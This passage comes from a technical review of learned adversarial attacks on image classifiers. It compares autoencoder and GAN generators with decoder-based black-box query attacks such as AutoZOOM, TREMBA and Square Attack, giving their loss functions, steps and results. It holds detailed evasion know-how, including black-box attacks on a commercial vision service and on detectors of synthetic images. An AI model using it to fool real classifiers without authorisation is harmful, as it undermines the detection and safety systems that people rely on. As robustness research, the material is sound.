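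| Whole image | Convolutions with smooth resizing | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Whole image | Larger convolutional network | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |
| Perturbation | First layers of the target model, then up-sampling | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| Perturbation | Convolutions, then fully connected | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |

The volcano results are odd, because Baluja and Fischer had chosen the learning rate, α and β in trials with volcano as the only target. These settings evidently worked for the whole-image networks but not for the perturbation networks, so the failures may be due more to poor tuning than to a weakness in the design.

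Each perturbation network added nearly the same pattern to every image, usually along the edges or in the corners. One of them put a faint soccer ball in the lower left of every picture. Baluja and Fischer suggest that one network's final fully connected layer caused this, because it has a separate weight for every pixel and channel. But the other network has no such layer and did the same. A simpler explanation is that the formula adds the original image back in, so G can succeed even if its output carries no information about that image.

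For every target label except volcano, the fully connected autoencoder caused 79% to 86% of images to be classified as the target this way. The fixed-pattern control is meant to detect this situation.

A whole-image network must use its input to reproduce it, and the changes it made differed from image to image. In a photograph of a dog, several networks left the sky almost untouched and altered the edges around the dog's face. These networks already reproduce fine detail badly, so placing the attack there adds little to the loss.

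The same weakness distorts the images more than necessary, because every reconstruction error adds distortion even when it doesn't help the attack. This probably explains why, on MNIST, pruning removed an even larger share of the changes made by a modified version of this network than of those made by FGSM.

### AE4DNN and the weight on misclassification

The group at VNU Hanoi replaced the second half of the loss. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, in *An Autoencoder-based Method for Targeted Attack on Deep Neural Network Models* (2021), describe AE4DNN, a convolutional autoencoder that minimises, averaged over the training images,

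((1 − β)/d) · ‖x − g(x)‖₂² + β · CE(f(g(x)), t)

Here d is the number of features and CE is the cross-entropy, −log of the probability that the target model assigns to t. β multiplies the label term, so a larger β means more distortion, the opposite of its effect in Baluja and Fischer's formula.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that cross-entropy makes the result depend less on the target model's original output. It also has more useful gradients. When a classifier is nearly certain, its probabilities barely respond to small changes in its underlying scores. A squared distance between probabilities then has almost no gradient, so the network learns little from the images that are furthest from success. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target label's score is that label's probability minus 1, which is close to −1 for such images. Cross-entropy also keeps falling as the target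 label's lead grows, even after that label ranks first.

To choose β, Nguyen and colleagues require the distance term to be at least as large as the label term at the start of training. Write D for the average of ‖x − g(x)‖₂²/d and C for the average cross-entropy, both measured with the autoencoder's untrained weights. Then

(1 − β) · D ≥ β · C, so D ≥ β · (D + C), and therefore β ≤ D / (D + C)

On MNIST the limit was about 0.015, so C was about 66 times as large as D. The limit varied by only 0.002 with different starting weights.

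The rule only narrows the search for β. D and C change as soon as training begins, so the inequality does not describe the trained network. It also gives no lower limit. With β = 0.0005, well inside the permitted range, only 12 of 1,000 training images became adversarial. Nguyen and colleagues still had to try seven values, and the best was 0.005, a third of the upper limit.

### Why a third of the attacks fail

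Nguyen and colleagues trained AE4DNN on 1,000 MNIST digits, with seven as the target label, and then ran it on sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 other digits. They trained a second autoencoder with Baluja and Fischer's loss for comparison. The larger sets must include digits the classifier was trained on, so "new" here means new to the autoencoder.

| Loss and weight | Average L2, new images | Success, training images | Success, new images |
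|---|---|---|---|
| AE4DNN, β = 0.001 | 4.65 | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| AE4DNN, β = 0.002 | 4.69 | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| AE4DNN, β = 0.003 | 4.99 | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| AE4DNN, β = 0.004 | 6.49 | 49.2% | 53.5% |
| AE4DNN, β = 0.005 | 6.38 | 66.1% | 67.7% |
| Baluja and Fischer's loss, weight 0.01 | 4.76 | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| Baluja and Fischer's loss, weight 0.005 | 6.28 | 34.0% | 39% |

In every row, success was slightly higher on new images than on training images. Overfitting would produce the opposite, so it can't explain the failures. The autoencoder generalised well from a thousand digits but failed on some of those digits themselves, either because the loss was lower when it failed on hard digits and distorted them less, or because training stopped at a poor solution. More training images would not fix the trade-off in the loss.

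At similar distortion, AE4DNN succeeded on 67.7% of new images and the earlier loss on 39%. However, the results on the training images suggest that individual runs vary a lot. Raising β from 0.005 to 0.006 should have increased both successes and distortion, but successes fell from 661 to 482 while the average L2 distance rose from 6.34 to 7.01. Baluja and Fischer's loss with a weight of 0.003 had more successes than that run (522) at a lower distance (6.8). Several runs per setting would show how much of the 29-point gap on new images comes from the loss.

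After training, generating 10,000 images took 1.6 seconds. AE4DNN's examples also transferred better to four other classifiers. With the best setting, these classifiers labeled 18.1% (LeNet-5) to 47.1% (VGG-16) of them as seven, compared with 6.4% to 39.1% for examples made with the earlier loss.

### A weak baseline

Nguyen and colleagues also compared AE4DNN with two per-image attacks, reporting the smallest and largest L2 distances for each method and the time each took to attack the same 1,000 images.

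| Attack | Smallest L2 | Largest L2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AE4DNN, including training | 3.85 | 6.34 | about 1 minute |
| Box-constrained L-BFGS | 2.34 | 7.4 | about 3 minutes |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 13.43 | 15.08 | about 30 minutes |

On these figures AE4DNN is faster than Carlini and Wagner's attack and its changes are far less visible, but the distances given for that attack are too large to be the best it can do. In their own paper, Carlini and Wagner got average L2 distances of 1.76 for a random target label and 2.60 for the hardest one, on an MNIST classifier with the same architecture and the same 99.5% accuracy. An attacker would get an L2 distance of 14 by changing each of the 784 features by half its range.

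The description of the baseline suggests what went wrong. Nguyen and colleagues start from x′ = x and repeat

x′ ← x′ − η · ∇f(x′)

where f is Carlini and Wagner's label term and η the step size. This leaves out the real attack's distance term, so nothing pulls the image back towards the original. One oversized step, or a threshold κ above zero, can leave it far past the boundary.

The comparison reverses when we use the published figures. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeds every time, while AE4DNN succeeds on two thirds of new images, with perturbations more than three times as large. AE4DNN's advantage is its speed, but its perturbations are nearly as large as those of FGSM at ε = 0.25.

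The figures for AE4DNN have a smaller problem. The largest distance in the comparison, 6.34, is also the average that Nguyen and colleagues report elsewhere for β = 0.005, so some examples at that setting must have been further from the original.

The group's later generator, PatternAttack, is meant to make the adversarial images more varied. It extends the transformation network with a stacked convolutional autoencoder and a choice of patterns that guide where it changes the image. One pattern covers all the pixels, another follows the boundary of the object, and a third uses a map of what the classifier associates with a class. The boundary pattern should also avoid many of the needless changes caused by redrawing the whole image.

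### Adding a discriminator

Other groups gave up redrawing the image and had the network output only a perturbation. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN, which borrows from generative adversarial networks. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell perturbed images from real ones while the generator learns to make that difficult. The generator minimises three terms:

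L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)]

L_adv is Carlini and Wagner's label term, averaged over images. L_GAN is low when the discriminator can't detect the perturbed images. The last term penalizes only the part of the perturbation's length above a chosen limit c, so the generator can make perturbations up to that length without a penalty from this term.

Xiao and colleagues tested these parts on MNIST, allowing each feature to change by at most 0.3. Attacks trained with a loss similar to Baluja and Fischer's, with a penalty on the full length and no discriminator, succeeded 86.2% of the time. Switching to the penalty with a limit raised this to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%. The first version kept the new label term, so the test doesn't cover the reranking function.

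The discriminator is meant to make images look real, so it is surprising that it also makes the attack stronger. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) tried a similar combination for universal perturbations and got worse results than without it. The benefit may depend on the dataset or on how carefully each group tuned the weights.

AdvGAN can also attack a hidden model. Xiao and colleagues first query that model on a set of images and train a surrogate to give the same outputs, a process called distillation. They then train the generator against the surrogate. In the static version, the surrogate learns only from ordinary images. The dynamic version alternates two steps:

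1. Update the generator against the current surrogate.
2. Send the generator's latest images to the hidden model, and retrain the surrogate on the answers as well as on the ordinary images.

| Hidden model | Static surrogate | Dynamic surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
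| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

A surrogate trained on ordinary images can match the hidden model's predictions on all of them but differ on the images a generator makes. The dynamic version corrects the surrogate on those generated images. It makes all the extra queries during training, so attacking a new image afterwards needs none.

Xiao and colleagues report "92.76% accuracy" for AdvGAN in a public contest to attack an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, and 88.93% when they had access to its weights. These figures can easily be mistaken for attack success rates, but they are the classifier's accuracy under attack. AdvGAN caused errors on at most 7.2% and 11.1% of the digits, compared with 98.3% on an undefended model, though it still took first place. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that AdvGAN's success against other adversarially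 trained models may not carry over to a wider range of attacks and defences.

### Fixing the size of the perturbation in advance

With a weighted loss, the attacker finds out only after training how large the perturbations are. Poursaeed and colleagues criticise Baluja and Fischer's networks for this and set the limit first. Their generator outputs a perturbation of any size, and a fixed step scales it down:

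δ = G(x) · min(1, ε / ‖G(x)‖)

If the limit is 10 and the largest change is 40, every change shrinks to a quarter of its size. The loss then needs no distance term.

For an untargeted attack, the generator is trained to minimise −log H, where H is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the correct label. Without the logarithm, maximising H would give almost no gradient for an image that the classifier gets right with 99% confidence, since the gradient with respect to the correct label's score has size 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. For an image that already fools the classifier, with a probability of 0.001 for the correct label, the size is about 1. Taking the logarithm divides these gradients by H, which changes their sizes to about 1 and 0.14, so the generator learns mainly from images that do not yet fool the classifier.

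The same design produces universal perturbations if the generator's input is a fixed random pattern instead of an image. With an L-infinity limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, these perturbations changed three networks' predicted labels for 80.1% to 83.7% of 50,000 ImageNet images. These rates are the baseline for an image-dependent generator with the same limit and target model.

### Generators against models they have not seen

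Later research has concentrated on attacking hidden models, where a generator trained on a surrogate has to transfer to the hidden model, but it has also spread to other uses. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) trains a reusable attack on detectors of AI-generated images. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) keeps FGSM but replaces its backward pass with a trained predictor of the gradient. This produces successful examples more than six times as fast, though with a lower success rate.

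*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests ten generator-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. LTP was the best of the seven untargeted attacks. Its generator is trained to push the output of one of the surrogate's middle layers as far as possible from its value for the clean image, rather than to change the surrogate's final answer, because different models have more in common in their middle layers. M3D, the best of the three targeted attacks, trains its generator against two surrogates and reduces the disagreement between them.

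The table compares them with plain iterated FGSM on a ResNet-50 surrogate. The first two columns of figures count any wrong label, and the last counts only the target label.

| Target model | Iterated FGSM, untargeted | LTP, untargeted | M3D, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 | 36.5% | 99.8% | 89.2% |
| Inception v3 | 17.7% | 98.8% | 59.0% |
| Swin (transformer) | 15.7% | 94.1% | 60.5% |
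| ViT (transformer) | 7.5% | 53.5% | 32.5% |
| HGD (removes noise first) | 5.9% | 97.3% | 80.2% |
| NRP (removes noise first) | 42.3% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| DiffPure (cleans with a diffusion model) | 8.7% | 26.0% | 1.7% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2% | 29.4% | 0.4% |
| Adversarially trained model | 39.7% | 41.1% | 0.2% |
| Average over all 13 models | 27.7% | 75.1% | 46.8% |

LTP transfers to ordinary convolutional networks almost without loss. Its 41.1% on the adversarially trained model is weak evidence of transfer, because iterated FGSM, which barely transfers to most other models, scored 39.7% on the same model. Most of these errors were probably on images that the model gets wrong without any attack. Such errors rarely affect the targeted success rates, since a model rarely picks the attacker's label by accident. M3D's targeted success rate was close to zero on four of the five defences.

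Wang and colleagues caution against comparing attacks from different categories, because attackers can combine them. Plain iterated FGSM is also a weak baseline. The strongest per-image attack in their benchmark, which first retrains the surrogate, averaged 86.4%.

Large numbers of labels are a further problem for targeted generators, because the transformation networks and AE4DNN need a separate network for each target label, which would mean 1,000 networks for ImageNet. *Once a MAN* (2019) trains a single network that lets the attacker choose the target label at the time of the attack. *Dual-Flow* (2025) also covers many labels with one model and tests it on eight. Further training on single labels improved the results, so sharing one model across labels makes the attack somewhat weaker. Per-image attacks did better on the surrogate but transferred poorly, which *Dual-Flow* attributes to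 overfitting to the surrogate's decision boundaries.

### Forty generators with forty patterns

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, found that LTP and a similar attack, BIA, still produce nearly the same circular texture on every image. LTP attacks a middle layer of VGG-16 that has 512 channels. They found that it strongly disturbed one channel, moderately disturbed a handful, and left about 83% largely unaffected. The most disturbed channels all responded to similar circular patterns.

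Their remedy is to train each generator to disturb a single channel:

1. Train 512 generators, one per channel, on 3% of the ImageNet training images. Each takes 15 minutes.
2. Rank them by how well they fool another model, DenseNet-121, and keep the best 40.
3. Train those 40 on the full training set.
4. Attack with the top-ranked generator. If more queries are available, try the next ones in order and count the attack as successful if any of them works.

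The next table shows the average share of 5,000 images whose label changed, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and an L-infinity limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale. GAP is Poursaeed and colleagues' method, and CDA is a later version with a different loss.

| Attack | 16 convolutional models | 7 transformers | 18 hybrid or efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 59.2% | 16.0% | 27.2% |
| CDA | 60.9% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
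| BIA | 64.8% | 18.9% | 32.7% |
| LTP | 71.5% | 15.5% | 35.4% |
| NAT, 1 query | 84.0% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| NAT, 10 queries | 93.9% | 44.9% | 74.1% |
| NAT, 40 queries | 96.2% | 53.5% | 79.1% |

NAT's generators were ranked using DenseNet-121, which is also one of the 16 convolutional test models. This has little effect on the averages. When Nakka and Alahi ranked the generators on VGG-16 instead, the 40-query results fell by at most about two points.

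LTP does much worse here than in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. On Swin it reached 17.9% instead of 94.1%, and on Visformer, a hybrid model, 44.6% instead of 98.4%. The smaller limit of 10 must account for part of the difference. The surrogate may account for more, but Wang and colleagues do not state which model each generator was trained on. We can therefore learn very little about a generator from its transfer rate without knowing the limit and the surrogate.

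NAT's variety comes from having many generators. Each one applies its own texture to image after image, so the large gain from 1 query to 10 could come from trying ten different patterns rather than from adapting to the image. Adding one saved perturbation from each generator to new images would test this. If the success rates stayed about the same, the attack could use 40 saved perturbations instead of the generators.

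## Searching in the space defined by a trained decoder

A generator trained on a surrogate model gives the attacker one guess per image. If the guess fails, an attacker who can query the hidden target model can keep searching, but without gradients each step requires queries. A decoder that turns a short code into a full-sized perturbation can reduce the number of queries needed, provided that it produces the right kind of perturbation.

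### What a gradient costs in queries

Without the target model's weights, the simplest way to estimate a gradient is to change one feature by a small amount h and see how the loss f responds:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h

Here eᵢ is 1 at feature i and 0 everywhere else. The method takes one query per feature and one for the unchanged image. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives a total of 268,204 queries for a 299 × 299 colour image. An iterated attack needs a new gradient at every step. If the attacker adjusts a code of 512 numbers instead, the same method takes 513 queries.

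An attack can also work with a poor estimate. Ilyas and colleagues gave FGSM the correct sign for a random 20% of the features and random signs for the rest. At ε = 0.05, it still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images. Most query attacks therefore measure the slope along a few random directions. For a random vector u of length 1, the estimate is

g = b · (f(x + βu) − f(x)) / β · u

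where β is a small step and b a scaling factor. Averaging over q directions takes q + 1 queries. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between this average and the true gradient is about √(q/d) when q is much smaller than d. With 20 directions, that is 0.009 for the 268,203 features and 0.2 for the 512-number code.

This comparison makes the code look better than it is, because the second cosine ignores any part of the gradient that the decoder can't reproduce. Suppose a linear decoder with k code numbers can reproduce a share s of the gradient's squared length. The number of directions needed for the same accuracy then falls by a factor of s·d/k. If the 512 numbers capture half of the squared length, the factor is 262. If they correspond to 512 random directions, s is only k/d and the factor is 1, so the attacker needs as many directions as before. A small code therefore helps only if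 the target model is sensitive to the perturbations the decoder produces from it.

### AutoZOOM and a decoder for ordinary images

Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, took their decoder from an ordinary autoencoder, which they had trained on unlabelled images. The attack drops the encoder and looks for a code z that minimises

‖D(z)‖₂² + λ · max(0, max{log Fⱼ(x′) : j ≠ t} − log Fₜ(x′)), with x′ = x + D(z)

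D is the decoder, F gives the target model's probabilities, and t is the target label. Although the decoder was never trained on adversarial perturbations, Tu and colleagues expected it to help because perturbations towards a label often faintly resemble an object with that label, and a decoder for images can produce such shapes.

Until the first success, each step of the search uses a single random direction in the code space, which requires two queries. After that, the attack can average over several directions per step to reduce the distortion more precisely. At regular intervals, it also multiplies λ by ten if no attempt has succeeded yet and halves it otherwise.

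The codes had 196 numbers for MNIST, 192 for CIFAR-10 and 3,072 for ImageNet. Tu and colleagues also tried replacing the decoder with bilinear resizing, which needs no training and smoothly enlarges a small perturbation to the size of the image. They tested both methods with their own gradient estimate and with that of ZOO, an earlier attack that measures one coordinate at a time. The table gives the mean number of queries before the first success in a targeted attack, with λ starting at 10.

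| Gradient estimate | Decoder | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Bilinear resizing | 13,325 | 10,015 | 2,226,405 |
| ZOO | Autoencoder | 12,102 | 4,893 | 1,588,920 |
| AutoZOOM | Bilinear resizing | 612 | 624 | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM | Autoencoder | 510 | 259 | 13,525 |

The abstract reports a reduction in queries of at least 93% relative to ZOO. Since ZOO searched a space of the same size, most of that reduction comes from the gradient estimate. When both attacks use bilinear resizing, random directions cut the queries by a factor of 16 on CIFAR-10 and 156 on ImageNet.

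Tu and colleagues also ran AutoZOOM directly on the pixels to measure the effect of the smaller space. The autoencoder reduced the number of queries by 35% to 40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by at least 95% on ImageNet, where the pixel version did not succeed within 200,000 queries.

The benefit of learning is the difference between the last two rows of the table: 17% on MNIST, 58% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on ImageNet. Training helped least on ImageNet, where the smaller space helped most, despite the advantage that the autoencoder's training images came from the same ten classes as the attacked images and the target labels. The 5% difference could be due to chance, since only 50 images were attacked.

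The CIFAR-10 result depends on the settings. The autoencoder's first successful perturbations were about a quarter larger than those from resizing, and when both decoders had to reach the same L2 limit, the autoencoder needed 991 queries and resizing needed 835. When λ started at 1 instead of 10, the autoencoder needed only 346 queries, compared with 1,006 for resizing.

The CIFAR-10 figures also suggest that searching a smaller space can take more queries. If the autoencoder's 259 queries were 35% to 40% fewer than the pixel version needed, the pixel version took about 400 to 430, compared with 624 for resizing. Tu and colleagues still recommend resizing for testing a model's robustness, because it needs no training and the autoencoder's advantage is sometimes marginal.

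### Gradient priors that need no training

Resizing works on large images because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by replacing each gradient with its averages over square tiles. Even with large tiles, the averaged gradient pointed in a fairly similar direction to the original.

The standard query attack at the time used natural evolution strategies (NES), which sample random changes around the current image, weight each by the resulting loss and average them. Ilyas and colleagues proved that this is nearly equivalent to a least-squares estimate, which is the best available if the gradient could be any vector. To do better, an attacker needs a prior, meaning some knowledge of the gradient before querying. The tiles provide one prior, and the attack's own history provides another, since the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity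 of about 0.9.

Their attack uses both by keeping a running estimate v of the gradient:

1. Draw a random direction u, and query the model after a small step along v + δu and another along v − δu.
2. Shift v along u towards whichever step raised the loss more, in proportion to the difference.
3. Move the image along v, and keep v for the next round.

With the tile prior, v holds one value per tile and colour channel instead of one per feature. The next table shows results for untargeted attacks on Inception v3, using 10,000 images and at most 10,000 queries per image. The query counts are averages over the images on which NES succeeded.

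| Attack | L-infinity, failures | L-infinity, queries | L2, failures | L2, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Previous gradient as prior | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Previous gradient and tiles | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

Comparing the attacks on the same images matters because the attack in the second row also succeeded on harder images. Those images raised its average over all its L-infinity successes to 1,781 queries, more than NES used.

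Both priors are simple facts about images and gradients that the researchers wrote into the attack by hand. To justify its training, a decoder has to save more queries than these priors do.

### TREMBA and a decoder trained on a surrogate

AutoZOOM's decoder learns what images look like but nothing about what fools a classifier. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding*, trained theirs to fool a surrogate. In their attack, TREMBA, an encoder E turns the image into a code z = E(x), and a decoder D turns the code into a perturbation:

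δ = ε · tanh(D(z))

The tanh keeps every change below ε. For a target label t, training minimises

max(max{Fₛ(x + δ)ⱼ : j ≠ t} − Fₛ(x + δ)ₜ, −κ)

where Fₛ gives the surrogate's logits. This is Carlini and Wagner's label term, with κ set to 200 to reward a large lead. The untargeted version uses the correct label's logit minus the highest of the others.

So far, this is a generator like Baluja and Fischer's transformation networks, except that it has a narrow code in the middle. The attacker then freezes the decoder and uses the hidden model to improve the code:

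1. Start from z = E(x) and query the model with the resulting image.
2. If the attack fails, draw 20 codes νᵢ from a normal distribution around z with standard deviation σ. Decode each one and query the model to get its loss Lᵢ.
3. Move the code away from the samples with a high loss: z ← z − η/(20σ²) · Σᵢ Lᵢ(νᵢ − z), where η is the step size.
4. Repeat until the attack succeeds or has used 50,000 queries.

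For ImageNet, Huang and Zhang trained on 49,000 images with four surrogates and tested on 1,000 other images. The following table shows the results against DenseNet-121, which was not among the surrogates, at ε = 1/32. The target label was "tench", a fish. With a transferred start, the search began from a PGD example made on the surrogates. The P-RGF attack mixes the surrogates' gradient into its random directions.

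| Attack | Targeted, success | Targeted, queries | Untargeted, success | Untargeted, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 95.7% | 12,538 | 100% | 1,235 |
| NES, transferred start | 96.6% | 8,627 | 100% | 838 |
| AutoZOOM | 32.0% | 37,628 | 94.6% | 4,567 |
| P-RGF | 91.8% | 11,563 | 100% | 709 |
| P-RGF, transferred start | 94.7% | 7,263 | 99.2% | 806 |
| TREMBA | 98.5% | 1,124 | 100% | 172 |

If an attack succeeds on fewer images than the most successful method, the averages count 50,000 queries for each image in the shortfall. This penalty accounts for most of AutoZOOM's average of 37,628 queries in the targeted test. Even so, AutoZOOM did worse than plain NES on the pixels, so its decoder seems to have excluded many of the perturbations that would have worked.

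TREMBA's advantage does not come from its short code. When Huang and Zhang shortened AutoZOOM's code to 512 numbers, its untargeted success rate across four target models fell from 94–96% to 64–72%. The perturbations TREMBA's decoder learned looked quite different from random noise. Those for the tench, for instance, contained patterns like fish scales.

It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from searching over the code. In an untargeted test at ε = 0.05, TREMBA succeeded on every image against VGG-19 and MobileNetV2 with an average of 8 queries. One round of the search uses 20 queries, so more than 60% of the images must have fooled the model at the first attempt. On those images, the encoder and decoder worked as an ordinary transfer attack. The targeted attack needed about 56 rounds on average, so the search clearly mattered there. A useful control would start from TREMBA's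 first perturbation and run NES on the pixels, but Huang and Zhang don't report one.

They also attacked two defended models, again with ε = 1/32 and any wrong label counting as success.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, queries | ImageNet, success | ImageNet, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 32.2% | 24,521 | 29.7% | 26,526 |
| AutoZOOM | 33.7% | 14,870 | 38.8% | 14,605 |
| P-RGF | 22.4% | 25,818 | 32.5% | 17,926 |
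| TREMBA | 42.7% | 2,528 | 49.6% | 5,985 |

In both cases the surrogate was a defended model of the same kind, so these results assume that the attacker knows which defence to expect. AutoZOOM beat NES here, and Huang and Zhang suspect that its smooth, low-frequency perturbations work better against defended models than against undefended ones.

On Google's Cloud Vision service, TREMBA changed the top label for nine of ten images with an average of 8 queries, while NES changed it for seven with an average of 245. Ten images are too few for a reliable success rate, but the difference in queries is large. Like the transformation networks, TREMBA needs a separate generator for every target label.

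### When a surrogate misleads the search

Huang and Zhang tried to give TREMBA a better starting point by first optimising the code on the surrogate. This cut the average number of queries from 5,985 to 4,771 on the defended ImageNet model, but nearly doubled it on the defended CIFAR-10 model, from 2,528 to 4,994. Fitting the surrogate more closely helps only to the extent that the target model has the same weaknesses.

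P-RGF is supposed to guard against this. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 query and transfer attacks, explain how it chooses its directions:

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r

Here v is the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1, and r is a random direction perpendicular to it. The attack uses some queries to estimate the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target model's, and sets λ based on that estimate.

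How similar the two gradients need to be depends on the number of features. For an ImageNet image, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.002 with the gradient, so a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.05 helps a lot. For an MNIST digit, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.036, so the same surrogate is hardly worth the queries needed to check it.

This may partly explain why P-RGF did so badly in Huang and Zhang's MNIST tests. It succeeded on 68.5% of the digits, compared with 97.9% for plain NES, even though the surrogate differed from the target model only in its weights.

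Starting from a transferred adversarial image can make the problem worse. On a fully connected MNIST classifier, it cut NES's average from 1,183 queries to 818 but lowered P-RGF's success rate from 90.4% to 68.4%. This is probably because the starting image already fools the surrogate, so the surrogate's gradient there gives little information about which further changes would fool the target model.

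TREMBA takes only a general set of patterns from the surrogate, so it doesn't depend on the surrogate's gradient at one particular image. But if the decoder's patterns don't affect the target model, TREMBA can't search outside them, whereas P-RGF can lower λ and search in all directions.

More recent attacks are designed to limit the harm from a bad surrogate. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) presents Prior-OPT, which needs only labels from the target model. It can combine the gradients of several surrogates, weighting each by its quality. GreedyPixel uses its surrogate only to decide which pixels to try first, so a poor one increases the number of queries but doesn't rule out any pixel. The label-only attack by Liu and colleagues is the most similar to AutoZOOM, but its autoencoder was trained on a surrogate's gradients instead of images.

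### Learning from several models or from pairs of images

An attacker with several surrogates can also train a network to adapt quickly to a new model. Du and colleagues did this in 2019 with a meta-attacker, a network that receives an image and predicts the gradient. As Mahmood and Rathbun describe it, training uses the true gradients of several known classifiers. For each classifier in turn, the network takes a few training steps from its current weights θ to new weights θᵢ′. It then moves a fraction of the way towards the average of the results:

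θ ← θ + ε · (1/n) Σᵢ (θᵢ′ − θ)

Here n is the number of classifiers and ε is a step size, not the distortion limit. This favours weights that need only a little further training for any of the classifiers. Every few steps of an attack, the attacker queries the hidden model to measure a small share of the gradient's coordinates and fine-tunes the network on them. The steps in between use the network's predictions and need no queries for the gradient. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet, the attack succeeded about as often as earlier ones and saved the most queries when it had a target label.

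NP-Attack (2020) goes back to learning from ordinary images. It uses a neural process, a network that can fill in an image from some of its pixels, and searches over the network's internal variables.

Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, describe three further attacks that rely on surrogates:

- **CGAttack** learns a probability distribution of adversarial perturbations that depends on the image. The attacker keeps some of the learned parameters fixed and updates the others with queries.
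- **MCGAttack** adds meta-learning, so that the generator adapts to a new target model with few queries.
- **DifAttack** trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate what an image shows from what makes it adversarial. The search then changes only the second part.

### Comparisons with simple baselines

Most of the results above come from the groups that designed the attacks. Mahmood and Rathbun found that papers on new attacks often leave out other leading methods. They compiled published results without rerunning the attacks. They also explained when two success rates can be compared, since attackers in different papers have different access and different distance limits.

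Square Attack, which their survey covers, is a demanding baseline for the methods in this section. It uses no gradient estimate, surrogate or training. For an L-infinity limit, it covers the image with vertical stripes, then repeatedly adds a square of random colour at a random position and keeps it if the loss improves. According to Mahmood and Rathbun, it failed less often and needed far fewer queries than several earlier attacks, including the one with gradient priors.

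In *SoK*, a review of 164 attacks on hidden models, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) tested whether a sophisticated use of surrogates beats a simple one. For the sophisticated use, they chose ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate gradients to choose its query directions. Its inventors had compared it with Square Attack, which had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave both attacks the same four surrogates. Their version of Square Attack first tries adversarial examples made on the surrogates, and searches only on the images where these fail.

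| Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

The simple combination needed less than a tenth of the queries. In this test, the surrogates were useful almost entirely for making the first guess, and guiding every later query with them was a poor use of the same information. Huang and Zhang did give NES a transferred start, but they could not test this stronger combination because Square Attack appeared twelve days after TREMBA. Their results therefore do not show whether TREMBA would beat it.

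Suya and colleagues also found that researchers rarely study the kind of access commercial services provide. Many services return scores for only the few most likely labels, and just one of the surveyed attacks was designed for this case. AutoZOOM and TREMBA both need the target label's score from the first query, so a targeted attack would get no usable signal until that label appeared on the list. With labels alone, the best targeted attack succeeded about 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to all the scores almost always succeed.

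Another untested assumption is that the attacker has images from a distribution like that of the target model's training data. The review found no attack designed for an attacker who has plenty of images but none from such a distribution, which is a realistic situation for someone who wants to train a decoder.

### Learned priors on newer classifiers

Song and colleagues compared four learned attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a limit of 100 queries each. The fourth, AdvFlow, uses NES to update a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns random noise into images or perturbations. The table gives untargeted success rates on a convolutional network from 2015 and three newer architectures.

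| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | MambaVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 18.6% | 5.8% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| DifAttack | 46.7% | 17.2% | 23.9% | 17.2% |
| CGAttack | 44.0% | 22.2% | 19.5% | 13.4% |
| MCGAttack | 82.6% | 49.4% | 23.8% | 20.9% |

MCGAttack's successful attacks on ResNet-50 took 4 queries on average, so most of them must have come from its first few guesses. On Swin, a transformer, it succeeded less than a third as often, and its successes took about 31 queries on average. Its prior was evidently a much better match for ResNet-50, and 100 queries were too few to correct it for Swin. The comparison doesn't include Square Attack, with or without a transferred start, so it can't show whether the learned priors were better than a simple search.

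MCGAttack and CGAttack were also slow. MCGAttack took 19 hours to train and then 17.5 minutes per image, and CGAttack took 4.3 hours and 12 minutes. Both attacks save queries but require a great deal of local computation, which an attacker who pays for each query might accept.

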